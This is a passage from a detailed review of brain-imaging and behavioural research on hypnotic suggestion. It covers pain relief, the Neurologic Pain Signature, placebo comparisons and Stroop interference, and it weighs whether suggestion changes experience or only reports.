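In a 2004 fMRI experiment, Derbyshire, Whalley and colleagues studied pain reported under hypnosis without any heat. Whalley describes the design in *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*. The team chose highly hypnotizable people who had shown that they could hallucinate pain, and attached a heat probe to one hand. In two conditions, participants expected the probe to become painfully hot. In one it did, and in the other it stayed off while the participants, under hypnosis, reported varying amounts of pain. In a third condition, they only imagined the pain.

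Real heat and suggested heat both activated the insula, the anterior cingulate, the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the body to the cortex. Imagined pain produced very little activity in these regions. If participants in the hypnosis condition had only been imagining pain and reporting it as real, their scans should have looked like those for imagined pain.

The comparison does not show that hypnosis can do what deliberate imagery cannot, because people who imagined pain had not been led to expect a hot probe. Expectation alone can activate much of the same network. In *The subjective experience of pain*, activity in the thalamus, insula, prefrontal cortex and anterior cingulate rose with the amount of pain people expected. A fairer control would have been to tell people who were not hypnotized that the probe was about to heat up. The selection of participants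 also favoured hypnosis, as it had in the colour experiment by Kosslyn and colleagues.

According to a caption in The Scientist's *Approaching Pain's Layers through Hypnosis*, primary somatosensory cortex was active only during suggested pain, not during real heat. This is hard to reconcile with the hot-water experiments, because if the region's activity measured the intensity of pain, real heat should have activated it too. The scanner may have missed the activity, as Hofbauer mentions that many scanning studies of pain have failed to detect it. But if real pain does not reliably activate the region, activity there is weak evidence that suggested pain is real.

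The same group next studied pain that patients already had. Fibromyalgia causes lasting pain in many parts of the body, usually without visible damage to explain it. In *Fibromyalgia pain and its modulation by hypnotic and non-hypnotic suggestion*, Derbyshire, Whalley and Oakley (2008) gave patients suggestions to raise and lower their pain during fMRI, once after a hypnotic induction and once without one. Reported pain changed significantly both times, and activity changed with it in a wide network that included the thalamus, insula, midcingulate cortex (the part of the cingulate just behind its front end) and both somatosensory areas.

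This is better evidence against the view that suggestion changes only what people report than activity in a single condition would be, because the brain measure varied with the size of the reported change. It also agrees with the colour experiment by McGeown and colleagues, in which suggestion worked without an induction, although the induction made more difference here. After it, patients reported more relief and more control over their pain, and activity changed more in the cerebellum, the insula, the anterior midcingulate and part of the parietal cortex. An induction could have this effect by putting people in a special state or by raising their expectations, especially if they believe that hypnosis is the real treatment and suggestion without it is a weaker version.

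In a follow-up study, *Suggestions to Reduce Clinical Fibromyalgia Pain and Experimentally Induced Pain* (2016), Derbyshire, Whalley and colleagues compared 13 fibromyalgia patients, who tried to alter their own pain, with 15 healthy people, who tried to alter pain from a heat source. Reported pain changed in parallel in the two groups, but brain activity did not. In a conference abstract, they interpreted the patients' scans as showing a change in pain regions and the healthy people's scans as showing cognitive control, meaning a deliberate effort to regulate their own thoughts and responses. If so, it is harder to treat all suggested pain relief as one process, because two people can give the same report after the same kind of suggestion while their brains do different things.

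### Hypnosis against pleasant imagery

*Increased cerebral functional connectivity underlying the antinociceptive effects of hypnosis* (Faymonville, Roediger and colleagues, 2003) reports the largest difference between hypnosis and a non-hypnotic task. The researchers screened 50 people and kept 19 who scored above 8 out of 12 for hypnotizability. A device on the right hand delivered painful heat, typically 47 °C, or harmless warmth. Participants had PET scans while resting, while imagining a pleasant memory, and while reliving pleasant memories after a hypnotic induction.

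On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the painful heat at 6.4 on average during rest, 5.6 during imagery and 3.2 during hypnosis. Hypnosis halved reported pain, while the small drop with imagery was not statistically significant. The fall from rest to hypnosis was nearly three times the standard deviation of the ratings, a very large effect. This is surprising because the hypnotist never mentioned pain. Whalley concludes from other studies that an induction without a suggestion of pain relief generally does little to relieve pain, and it had no measurable effect in Hofbauer's experiment. The pleasant memories, or the relief that participants expected from hypnosis, probably caused much of the drop.

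The much smaller effect of deliberate imagery with similar content is only weak evidence for special means, because the two conditions were far from equal. In the hypnosis condition, an anaesthetist with long experience of hypnosis in surgery gave participants three minutes of muscle relaxation and suggestions adapted to each of them. In the imagery condition, the researchers asked participants to "simply imagine" a memory and urged them not to slip into hypnosis. A memory may not distract people much if they are trying not to become too absorbed in it. The experiment also lacked a condition in which people tried as hard as they could to reduce the pain by their own methods.

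Other work suggests that imagery can't fully explain the pain relief, however. Whalley describes a 1995 experiment in which Hargadon and colleagues gave suggestions of pain relief to 66 highly hypnotizable people. The researchers encouraged imagery in one condition and forbade it in another, and pain fell by a similar amount in both. If participants obeyed, something other than imagery must have reduced their pain in the second condition, such as attention, expectation, or a process that deliberate effort doesn't involve.

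Faymonville and colleagues measured how closely blood flow in the midcingulate cortex rose and fell with blood flow elsewhere in the brain in each condition. During hypnosis, the link became stronger with several regions, including the insula on both sides, the right prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and the brainstem. They took this as a sign that the midcingulate adjusts a wide network that handles pain. The correlations cannot establish that direction of influence, and the researchers note that another region, such as part of the thalamus, could be driving both the midcingulate and the regions linked to it. Their statistical method also limits the conclusions to the 19 people they scanned.

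The finding also complicates the Montreal distinction between brain regions that track the intensity of pain and those that track its unpleasantness. In an earlier analysis of part of the same group, midcingulate activity had followed reductions in both, whereas a strict distinction would predict that it followed unpleasantness alone.

### Brain activity while people listen

In all of these experiments, researchers scanned people after a suggestion had taken effect or while it was doing so. Desmarteaux, Streff and colleagues (2021), in *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation*, also scanned people while they listened to the suggestion. They analysed fMRI data from 24 people not selected for hypnotizability. After an induction, a recorded voice suggested that one foot was turning into metal, which conducts electricity, or into rubber, which blocks it. In a neutral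 condition, the voice told participants to feel pain as they normally would. Each suggestion lasted between one and a half and just over two minutes, and a series of painful shocks at the ankle followed.

Participants rated the pain at 46 out of 100 in the neutral condition, 56 after the metal suggestion and 40 after the rubber suggestion. These changes were about half and a third of a standard deviation, much less than Faymonville and colleagues had found in their selected group. Hypnotizability correlated at 0.68 with the increase in pain after the metal suggestion and at −0.56 with the change after the rubber suggestion, so more hypnotizable people tended to have more relief.

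While people listened to either suggestion, activity fell in the anterior midcingulate and in the parietal operculum, which includes secondary somatosensory cortex. Activity rose in the parahippocampal gyrus, which is involved in memory and context. People with larger changes during the suggestion later had larger changes in their brain response to the shocks. For example, people whose operculum activity fell more during the metal suggestion later had a larger rise in the response of the anterior cingulate and anterior insula. Those whose operculum activity fell more during the rubber suggestion had a larger drop in the response of the cingulate, posterior insula and thalamus.

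This is hard to explain if suggestion changes only what people report, because the predictive activity came before there was any shock to report, and the activity it predicted was a response to the shock, not a rating. But Desmarteaux and colleagues found no reliable difference in brain activity between listening to the metal suggestion and listening to the rubber one, although the two had opposite effects on pain. The early activity may therefore show how deeply a person engaged with the voice, while the words determined whether pain went up or down. Such engagement is an ordinary process, and people can imagine a rubber foot on purpose.

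"Predict" here also means only that the researchers found correlations across 24 people. They did not test these correlations on anyone new. The correlations show that some people's brains responded more than others' at both stages, but not that activity during the suggestion caused the later change.

### Reading a mental state off an active region

Nearly all of these interpretations involve reverse inference, which means concluding that someone is in a mental state because a certain brain region is active. Studies usually find that pain activates the cingulate, but an active cingulate does not prove that someone is in pain, because other things can activate it too.

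How reliably activity in a brain region indicates a mental state depends on how often the region is active without that state and how likely the state was to begin with. Suppose a region is active in 90% of cases with pain and 30% of cases without it. If pain is present in half of all cases, then out of every 100 cases, 45 have both pain and activity and 15 have activity without pain, so activity raises the probability of pain from 50% to 75%. If pain is present in only 10% of cases, activity raises its probability to 25%. If the region responded only to pain, activity would raise the probability to 100% in both situations.

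The cingulate responds to much more than the unpleasantness of pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) notes that most imaging studies of acute pain find activity in the anterior midcingulate, and that researchers long thought its cells might encode the intensity of pain. They now attribute that role to the secondary somatosensory cortex and the insula, and connect the anterior cingulate with attention, arousal, the urge to withdraw and the control of pain. Rainville observed that cingulate activity increased after a hypnotic induction with no suggestion about pain, and he could not tell whether this reflected attention or the control of arm muscles. Hofbauer cites recordings from the human cingulate in which single pain-responsive cells responded to how hot a stimulus was, which is closer to intensity than to unpleasantness.

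Desmarteaux and colleagues interpreted reduced activity in the anterior midcingulate differently depending on the context. When activity fell as people listened, the researchers proposed that the listeners needed less cognitive control. When the same region responded less to shocks after the rubber suggestion, they proposed that a weaker pain signal was reaching the cortex. Both readings are plausible, but the activity alone did not distinguish them. Less control, or less attention to the foot, could also explain the weaker response to the shocks.

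Reverse inference is safest when other evidence already makes the mental state likely. In the hot-water experiments, the water was painful, and researchers only had to determine whether the pain's unpleasantness or intensity had changed. When Derbyshire and colleagues left the probe switched off, no external stimulus made pain likely. The evidence that participants felt pain consists of their own reports and activity in regions that expectation can also activate. To rely less on such evidence, researchers have turned to measures tied more closely to a harmful stimulus, such as spinal reflexes and the Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern of activity across many brain regions.

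## Measures tied to the incoming pain signal

When someone burns a hand, nerve fibres carry a signal to the spinal cord, which relays it through the thalamus to the cortex. A suggestion of pain relief could weaken that signal on the way, or leave it intact and change how the brain interprets it. These possibilities are hard to distinguish from activity in the cingulate or insula, because both regions respond to much besides pain. Spinal reflexes and the Neurologic Pain Signature are more closely tied to the incoming signal.

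### The withdrawal reflex

A painful shock at the ankle makes the leg pull back, and this reflex is generally larger when the shock hurts more. Rousseaux, Giguère and colleagues (2025) measured the reflex in *Comparison of Experimental Pain Modulation by Hypnosis, Virtual Reality and Virtual Reality Hypnosis*. They stimulated a nerve behind the outer ankle and recorded electrical activity in a muscle at the back of the thigh between 90 and 150 milliseconds later.

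The spinal cord produces the reflex without a decision from the brain, and the recording ends before most people could move the leg on purpose. Nobody can shrink the reflex by saying that the shock didn't hurt. But the brain sends signals down the cord that strengthen or weaken the reflex, and a person might influence these signals by relaxing or thinking of something else. A smaller reflex after a suggestion would therefore be evidence against the report-only account, but it wouldn't show whether the suggestion worked through a special process or through ordinary ones such as relaxation and distraction.

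Rousseaux and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Kiernan and colleagues among the evidence that hypnotic suggestion can change the reflex. The direction of the change can differ between people. In *Different strategies of modulation can be operative during hypnotic analgesia* (1998), Danziger, Santarcangelo and colleagues suggested to 18 highly hypnotizable people that their left leg could not feel pain, then gave shocks to that leg. Everyone's pain threshold rose, and everyone's reflex changed by at least 20%. The reflex became much weaker in 11 people and much stronger in the other seven, although pain thresholds rose by a similar amount in both groups.

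The seven people whose leg reflex grew stronger are a problem for any theory that hypnotic pain relief works by blocking the signal in the spinal cord. Danziger and colleagues proposed that people use different strategies. All of them may turn their attention away from the shock, which would explain why a late electrical response in the brain shrank in both groups. Some also suppress the leg reflex in the spinal cord, while in others the reflex grows. A stronger reflex doesn't necessarily mean that a stronger pain signal reached the brain, because the reflex also depends on how ready the nerve cells that drive the muscle are to fire.

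The reflex may also have drifted for reasons unrelated to pain relief. If it were equally likely to rise or fall in each person, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur about half the time. The large change in every participant makes random drift less plausible, but the split is not evidence that suggestion generally lowers the reflex.

Rousseaux and colleagues used a weaker form of hypnosis. They played 24 healthy people a recorded induction followed by suggestions of relaxation and comfort, none of which mentioned pain. In a second condition, participants watched a silent underwater scene in a virtual reality headset, and in a third they had both. The team measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which are how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The Bayes factor for a smaller reflex was only 2.1 for hypnosis, compared with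 10.9 for virtual reality and 14 for the combination. Again, some people's reflexes grew during hypnosis.

Even these figures are generous, because each is the highest the team obtained across a range of prior assumptions about the size of the effect. The untreated condition also always came first, so people may simply have got used to the shocks. The more useful comparison, between hypnosis and virtual reality, gave moderate evidence of no difference, as one would expect if relaxation or distraction caused whatever change there was.

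### How the Neurologic Pain Signature works

In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues tried to predict pain from the pattern of activity across the brain instead of from one region at a time. They scanned 20 people while a device on the forearm delivered harmless warmth or one of three levels of painful heat, then averaged each person's scans at each level. A machine-learning program weighted each small location in a set of pain-related areas so that the weighted activity would predict people's pain ratings.

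To score a new scan, a researcher multiplies the activity at each location by its weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × activity 1) + (weight 2 × activity 2) + … + (weight n × activity n)

Suppose the signature had only three locations, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. If their activity is 2, 1 and 1, the score is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. If activity at the first location drops to 1, the score falls to 0.6. The same drop at the third location would raise the score, because its weight is negative. The real signature has large positive weights in the thalamus, the insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and part of the anterior cingulate.

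Wager and colleagues avoided the circularity that affected the colour study by Kosslyn and colleagues. They predicted each person's ratings using weights derived from everyone else's data, and the predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.74. They then applied the final weights to 33 new people in a different scanner and distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with 93% sensitivity and specificity.

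A third group was 40 people who still felt rejected after a recent break-up. Looking at a photograph of the former partner activated many of the regions that respond to painful heat. But when Wager and colleagues compared two scans from the same person, the signature score was higher for heat than for the photograph in 95% of cases. The score did not reliably distinguish photographs of the former partner from photographs of a friend. A high score is therefore much better evidence of physical pain than cingulate activity is.

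In the fourth experiment, 21 people received the opioid painkiller remifentanil twice, once knowing they were getting it and once after the researchers had told them they were getting no drug. The signature's response to painful heat fell by 53% at the peak concentration, and knowing about the drug did not change the size of the drop.

The signature still does not directly measure the signal arriving from the skin. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation on Pain* points out that the signature follows felt pain more closely than the stimulus and responds more strongly when the same heat hurts more. It probably reflects both the incoming signal and some of the emotional response to it.

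### What a placebo does to the signature

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the Neurologic Pain Signature to hypnotic pain relief. The closest evidence comes from placebo studies, which can also involve a verbal suggestion of relief, as when an experimenter rubs in a plain cream and calls it a strong anaesthetic.

Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018), in *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, collected individual scans from 603 healthy people in 20 experiments. The placebos included creams, infusions, pills and sham acupuncture, and each experiment compared pain with and without the placebo at the same stimulus intensity. Placebos lowered pain ratings by about 11 points out of 100, or 0.66 standard deviations, and lowered the neurologic pain signature by 0.08 standard deviations.

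A small effect on the signature would mean little if the signature were insensitive to changes in the incoming pain signal. Zunhammer and colleagues therefore compared placebos with changes that do reduce that signal. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Change | Pain ratings | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo, all 20 experiments | −0.66 | −0.08 |
| Heat lowered by 0.4 °C, separate data | −0.63 | about −0.4 |
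| Placebo, two experiments with remifentanil | −0.79 | −0.11 |
| Remifentanil, same two experiments | −0.77 | −1.10 |

Cooling the probe by 0.4 °C relieved pain about as much as a placebo did, but lowered the signature five times as much. The placebo lowered the signature as much as cooling the probe by roughly 0.1 °C would. The contrast with remifentanil is even greater, although it rests on only two experiments, including the drug study by Wager and colleagues.

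The effect on the signature may not be zero. People who reported more relief tended to have a larger drop in the signature (r = 0.23), and among those with above-median relief the drop was 0.22 standard deviations. This correlation is hard to explain if people reported relief only to be polite. But the drop in the signature accounts for only about 5% of the differences in reported relief between people, so most of the reported relief must have another source.

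A larger single experiment, published in 2024, found no placebo effect on the signature. The researchers gave 392 people an inert cream called Prodicaine and scanned them during painful heat and pressure. The cream reduced reported pain by 0.53 standard deviations for heat and 0.34 for pressure. The signature rose with the strength of the stimulus, as expected. For heat, the data were 23 times more likely if the cream had no effect on the signature than if it had some effect, and for pressure they were 28 times more likely.

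The team had also chosen seven brain regions closely linked to the incoming signal, including parts of the thalamus and the posterior insula. The placebo did not reduce the response to heat in any of them. During pressure, activity in six of the seven was higher with the placebo than without it, although people reported less pain. The researchers had not expected this increase and could not fully explain it, but a blocked signal would have lowered activity in these regions.

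### Words alone and words with a demonstration

Many placebo experiments use conditioning as well as telling participants that a cream will relieve pain. The experimenter secretly turns the stimulus down whenever it touches the treated skin, so that the cream seems to work, and then tests the placebo effect by stimulating treated and untreated skin equally. Hypnotists do not usually give such a demonstration, so placebos that rely on words alone are a better comparison for hypnosis.

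*Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned vs. verbally induced placebo analgesia* (Spisak et al., 2026) compared placebo effects from conditioning and from verbal suggestion, using scans of 409 people from 16 experiments. Both kinds raised activity in prefrontal and parietal areas during pain and lowered it in the insula and primary sensory areas. People reported more relief with conditioning than with verbal suggestion, and the decreases in sensory and insular areas were larger. Conditioning also strengthened the link between a person's relief and the drop in the Neurologic Pain Signature.

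If hypnotic suggestion works like a purely verbal placebo, it should affect the signature even less than the average placebo does. This prediction is tentative, partly because the study drew on the same international consortium as the 2018 analysis, so many of the participants are probably the same people. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* (Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the full set of 603, also found no significant difference between the two kinds of placebo. Nor does conditioning alone guarantee a change in the signature, as the experiment with 392 people used conditioning for heat and found no change.

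Other work suggests that expectation can sometimes affect the incoming pain signal. Neuroscience News' *What You Expect Shapes How Much Pain You Feel* describes research in which visual cues that shaped expectations changed a brain marker of pain, while information about a placebo treatment did not. *Cortico-midbrain-spinal mechanisms underlying placebo analgesia* (2026) combined brain and spinal cord scans from the same people and concluded that a pathway from the midbrain to the spinal cord helps turn expected relief into reduced pain. Its statistical analysis can show that the pathway's activity is consistent with this role, but not that relief depends on the pathway. Both findings are compatible with the pooled results if the effect on the incoming signal is usually small and varies with the method.

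### What an unchanged signature leaves open

An unchanged signature score does not, on its own, show why a pain rating fell. Suppose a woman rates a hot probe at 55 without a placebo and 40 after one, but her signature score is the same both times. She may feel the same pain and be giving the answer the experimenter wants. The burning may feel just as strong but less threatening, so she judges it more mildly. Or the burning may feel weaker because her experience depends on later processing that the signature does not measure.

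The way Wager and colleagues built the signature makes this limitation worse. They averaged the scans at each heat level, so the differences the program learned from were mostly due to heat. Brain activity that changes with belief while the heat stays constant was unlikely to be given any weight. A suggestion could alter such activity, and the experience that goes with it, without changing the score. Zunhammer and colleagues (2018) similarly stress that the signature is not a complete model of pain and that a placebo may change how pain feels without affecting the signature.

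Researchers therefore looked for changes elsewhere in the brain. In the 2021 analysis, placebos slightly reduced pain-related activity in the right insula and a few other areas. People who reported more relief had larger decreases in the thalamus, the insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the midcingulate. Brain activity had therefore changed along with the ratings, but Zunhammer and colleagues left open whether the decreases reflect a weaker incoming signal or changes in emotion and decision-making.

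A second signature, described in *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception*, reflects later processing more directly. It comes from a program trained on data from 137 people to predict the part of their pain ratings that the stimulus and the first signature could not explain. The signature includes brain areas involved in motivation, memory and control, and it helps explain how expectation and perceived control affect pain. In the experiment with 392 people, the placebo lowered this signature for both heat and pressure.

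That result is evidence against the simplest version of the report-only account, but it does not show whether people feel less pain. Because the program learned from ratings, the second signature may include activity involved in judging pain or choosing a number. A participant who convinces herself to give a lower rating might produce some of the same change as one whose pain has faded.

### From placebo to hypnosis

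Placebo results would apply to hypnosis most easily if the same people responded to both for the same reasons, but there is little evidence that they do. Parsons, Bergman and colleagues, in *Direct verbal suggestibility as a predictor of placebo hypoalgesia responsiveness*, tested 57 people with a placebo cream and conditioning. Hypnotizability hardly correlated with placebo relief (r = 0.11), but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship.

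In a second experiment, the team tested 78 people without conditioning and measured their response to suggestions outside hypnosis. The correlation between suggestibility and placebo relief was 0.27, and it disappeared when the researchers controlled for how much relief people expected. Suggestible people apparently formed stronger expectations, which were associated with less pain. The correlations in the two experiments did not differ reliably, and the experiments used different scales as well as different procedures, so conditioning may not explain the difference in correlation. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 10% of the variation in placebo relief. Earlier studies had also produced conflicting results on whether the two traits are related.

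Both guarded against compliance better than most experiments. Parsons and colleagues lowered people's suggestibility scores if their responses to suggestion had felt voluntary, and the experimenters who ran the placebo tests did not know anyone's score. But they measured placebo relief only by people's ratings, so they could not rule out that people reported relief out of a wish to please.

Guestini and Parris, in *The Relationship Between Dissociated Measures of Inhibition and Hypnotic and Placebo Analgesia*, tested 54 people's responses to cold pain after a hypnotic suggestion, after a placebo and with neither. Both treatments worked, hypnosis apparently more strongly. Performance on a sentence-completion test, which measures how well people hold back an obvious answer, predicted how much the placebo raised their pain threshold. The data moderately favoured no such relationship for hypnosis.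 This hints that hypnosis and placebo work through different processes, though the results for pain tolerance were inconclusive for both treatments.

There are other reasons for caution in applying placebo results to hypnosis. A placebo works partly through a false belief about a treatment, whereas a hypnotist can tell people directly that their hand is going numb. *Complex Role of Hypnotizability in the Cognitive Control of Pain* reports that hypnotizability predicts the response to direct suggestions of pain relief, with or without an induction, more consistently than it predicts the response to placebos. Placebo studies also mostly take whoever volunteers, while brain studies of hypnosis typically use highly responsive people. A small average effect in placebo studies therefore does not rule out a larger one in such people.

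Brain scans show some signs that hypnotic pain relief involves a change close to the incoming signal. In *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017) analysed scans of 17 people who had received painful heat on the right hand, with and without hypnotic suggestions of pain relief. The left posterior insula responded less during hypnosis. The researchers had adjusted the heat to each person's current pain threshold, so the probe was on average 1.3 °C hotter during hypnosis, which should have made the response stronger. However, *Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* concludes that hypnosis changes late electrical responses to painful stimuli more consistently than early ones, which fits better with a change in later processing.

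Braboszcz and colleagues compared activity region by region and did not calculate a signature score. Calculating one from existing fMRI scans would require little more than the signature's weights and a map of each person's activity, ideally from an experiment that used the same stimulus in both conditions. If the score fell as far as it does with remifentanil, the effect of hypnotic suggestion would differ sharply from that of a placebo. If the score barely changed while reported pain fell by half, the case that suggestion blocks the signal would be weak, and researchers looking for a change in experience would have to focus on what the brain does with the signal afterwards.

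## The Stroop task as a test that is hard to fake

In most pain experiments, the main sign that a suggestion has worked is a lower pain rating, which people can give without feeling less pain. The Stroop task, which the psychologist John Ridley Stroop published in 1935, measures speed and errors instead. People see words in coloured ink and identify the ink colour while ignoring the word. They are slower when the word names a different colour, so a suggestion that makes the word seem meaningless should make them faster.

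### How the task works

The times below are averages for 57 students who pressed one of four keys to indicate the ink colour (Palfi, Parris and colleagues, 2022, *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference*).

| Type of trial | Example | Correct answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | RED in red ink | red | 682 ms |
| Neutral | LOT in red ink | red | 730 ms |
| Incongruent | RED in blue ink | blue | 808 ms |

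The conflicting word slowed these students by 808 − 730 = 78 ms, their Stroop interference. The matching word sped them up by 48 ms, which psychologists call facilitation. Interference can reach 100 to 200 ms when people say the colour aloud, according to MacLeod and Sheehan (2003), in *Hypnotic control of attention in the Stroop task*. Long practice does not remove the interference, and offering people money for good performance reduces the Stroop effect by about 10 ms at best.

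Suppose a hypnotist tells a woman that the words will look like meaningless symbols. She can say they do, whether or not it is true. But if she still reads the word RED when it appears in blue, she will be slower to name the ink color, and claiming not to understand the word won't remove the delay.

She could still shrink the interference by slowing down on neutral trials, because it is a difference between two times. If she still took 808 ms on incongruent trials but slowed from 730 to 800 ms on neutral ones, her interference would fall from 78 to 8 ms without any improvement. A smaller difference is therefore convincing only if she also responds faster on incongruent trials.

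In 1985 MacLeod and Sheehan tested one highly hypnotizable man, who named the colour of a bar with a word printed below it. In an ordinary block of trials, his median time was 602 ms with conflicting words and 509 ms with a row of Xs, an interference of 93 ms. After a hypnotic induction, they told him that he could not read. His times were then 651 and 653 ms, so the interference had vanished.

MacLeod and Sheehan found this result impressive. They had included congruent trials to catch a participant who slowed down only on the Xs, because such a person would show unusually large facilitation. The man did show this large facilitation when he received the instruction without an induction. Under hypnosis his facilitation stayed small, but only because he also slowed down on congruent trials, from 512 to 638 ms. He took 49 ms longer with conflicting words than before, too. His interference disappeared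 because the easy trials had become as slow as the hard ones, which anyone could do on purpose.

### Words as meaningless symbols

*Hypnotic Suggestion and the Modulation of Stroop Interference* (Raz, Shapiro and colleagues, 2002) tested 16 people who were highly responsive to suggestion and 16 who were less responsive. Everyone did the task with and without a posthypnotic suggestion. The hypnotist told them that, after a clap, meaningless symbols would appear on the screen, like the characters of a language they did not know. The hypnotist also said that they would look straight at the symbols but attend only to the ink colour, and that they would find the task easy.

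The suggestion eliminated interference in the highly responsive group and did not significantly reduce it in the other group. *Hypnosis and Attention / Conflict*, a summary of this research by Hypnosis and Suggestion, notes that response times changed most on incongruent trials, where a change is hardest to fake. Raz and colleagues concluded that the result challenges the common view that skilled readers cannot help recognizing a word. They proposed that the suggestion changes how the brain processes words in a way that people cannot achieve voluntarily, which is a version of the special-means account.

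But the experiment did not test whether people could do the same voluntarily, because it compared the suggestion with doing the task normally. The suggestion also combined an instruction to see gibberish, a reminder to concentrate on the ink, and an assurance that the task would be easy. Any of these might have helped.

In 2005 Raz, Jin Fan and Michael Posner repeated the test with fMRI and with electrical recordings from the scalp. Science News' *Hypnosis subdues the visual brain* reports 16 participants. The suggestion removed the interference during the electrical recordings and reduced it in the scanner. It also reduced activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which normally becomes more active when responses conflict, and in visual areas at the back of the brain. The team took this to mean that the suggestion had weakened the visual processing of the words, leaving less conflict for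 the cingulate to respond to.

Raz told BioEd Online that the effect "was not social compliance". The scans make it harder to argue that people were only saying what the hypnotist wanted, but they add little evidence about how participants reduced the conflict. Someone who deliberately looked slightly away from each word would also process less of it in visual cortex and face less conflict, so their scan might look much the same.

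### How large the effect is

A systematic review by Raturi, Narayanan and Jena, *EEG-Korrelate der Suggestions-induzierten Stroop-Interferenz-Reduktion bei hochsuggestiven Personen* (2024), combined 16 estimates from 14 studies with a total of 318 highly suggestible participants. On average, suggestion reduced interference by 0.65 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89). It also reduced errors by 0.47 standard deviations, based on 185 people.

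Every estimate went in the same direction, but the average is probably too high. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Raturi and colleagues removed two extreme results before calculating these averages. One was the improvement in accuracy from the 2005 brain-imaging experiment, which was far larger than the others. An effect that large in so few people is more likely due to chance than to an unusually powerful suggestion.

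The effect also seems smaller than it did in 2002. Later studies have typically found that the suggestion halves interference instead of eliminating it. In the largest test discussed below, with 48 people, it reduced interference by just over a quarter.

In *Now You See One Letter, Now You See Meaningless Symbols* (2021), Perri and colleagues tested two suggestions on people recruited regardless of their hypnotizability. One was meant to change how the words looked, and the other whether they had meaning. Both reduced errors, about equally in people of medium and high hypnotizability, but neither changed response times or interference.

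Fewer errors are also a real improvement, but ordinary expectation can produce them. In *Placebo-Suggestion Modulates Conflict Resolution in the Stroop Task*, researchers led people who were not hypnotized to expect that a sham treatment would change how many errors they made. This changed how much conflicting words affected their accuracy, but not how much those words slowed their responses.

### Separating the suggestion from the induction

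In 2006 Raz, Irving Kirsch and colleagues gave the suggestion to highly suggestible people without first hypnotizing them, and interference fell much as it had after an induction. Raturi and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations with an induction and 0.59 without one, and the uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the difference. These figures do not support the claim in their discussion that suggestions worked much better without hypnosis. A modest benefit from the induction is still possible, because they found no study that compared suggestions with and without an induction in the same group.

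Egner, Jamieson and Gruzelier (2005), in *Hypnosis decouples cognitive control from conflict monitoring processes of the frontal lobe*, tested the opposite combination, an induction without any suggestion about the words. They scanned 11 people high in hypnotizability and 11 low in it during a Stroop task, once normally and once after the induction. The induction did not affect speed or accuracy in the scanner. But in the highly hypnotizable group, it increased the anterior cingulate's response to conflict (p < 0.05), whereas Raz's team had found a decrease after their suggestion.

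In the same people, an area at the side of the frontal lobe that helps keep attention on the relevant feature did not become more active. Egner and colleagues concluded that hypnosis had disconnected the detection of conflict from the control that normally resolves it. A separate EEG session gave this idea some support. After the induction, rapid electrical activity at the middle and left front of the scalp became less synchronized in the highly hypnotizable group.

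If the two systems had become disconnected, performance should arguably have suffered. Egner and colleagues suggest that the gap of about ten seconds between words prevented this, since earlier studies that found more errors after an induction used much shorter gaps. That is plausible, but the cingulate responds to many things, and greater activity without a loss of speed could also reflect extra effort. The safer conclusion is that an induction alone does not produce the improvement. The International Society of Hypnosis (2026) also reports that without a specific suggestion, an induction leaves performance on such tasks unchanged or makes it worse.

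### Looking away and blurring

The simplest explanation for reduced interference is that people avoid seeing the word clearly. They could look at a point beside it, or relax their eyes until the letters are too blurred to read but the colour is still visible.

Raz and colleagues tried to rule this out in 2003. They put drops in highly suggestible people's eyes to stop them from changing focus, then corrected their vision with lenses so that the words were sharp. The suggestion still reduced interference. They also filmed participants' eyes, and judges who watched the recordings could not tell the high and low responders apart. Palfi and colleagues point out that the drops can leave some ability to focus, especially in young people, and that a judge watching a video may miss small eye movements.

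Palfi and colleagues tested in 2022 whether these tricks produce the same response times as the suggestion. Without mentioning hypnosis, they asked 57 students, most of medium hypnotizability, to use four strategies in separate blocks. The students looked away from the word, blurred their vision, focused on a single letter, or silently repeated what they were supposed to do.

Looking away reduced interference from 78 to 13 ms, and blurring reduced it to 45 ms. Ordinary people can therefore reduce Stroop interference as much as the suggestion does, or more, with a trick that takes seconds to explain. But they did not respond faster to conflicting words. Looking away slowed responses to neutral words by 72 ms and to conflicting words by 7 ms, so interference shrank mainly because the neutral trials became harder. In a second experiment with 34 people, both strategies made responses to conflicting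 words slower than usual. The hypnotized man in 1985 had slowed in a similar way.

The suggestion, by contrast, usually makes people respond faster to conflicting words. Looking away and blurring are therefore unlikely to explain its effect, at least if everyone uses the same strategy, but people may use different ones. When Palfi and colleagues combined data from the strategies that different students found easiest, including silent repetition, they could not tell whether students responded faster to conflicting words. The results for single-letter focus alone and repetition alone were also inconclusive.

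Other ordinary methods may come closer. Palfi and colleagues cite an experiment in which competing against another person for a reward cut interference by more than half. They also describe studies in which imagining having dyslexia reduced interference. When people answered by pressing keys, it also made them faster on incongruent trials, as the word-blindness suggestion does. The participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted, but they would still have needed some way of getting faster.

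### A plain request

An experimenter can test whether the suggestion does more than deliberate effort by asking the same people to produce the effect on purpose. Palfi and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with 48 highly suggestible students, after registering the main analysis in advance.

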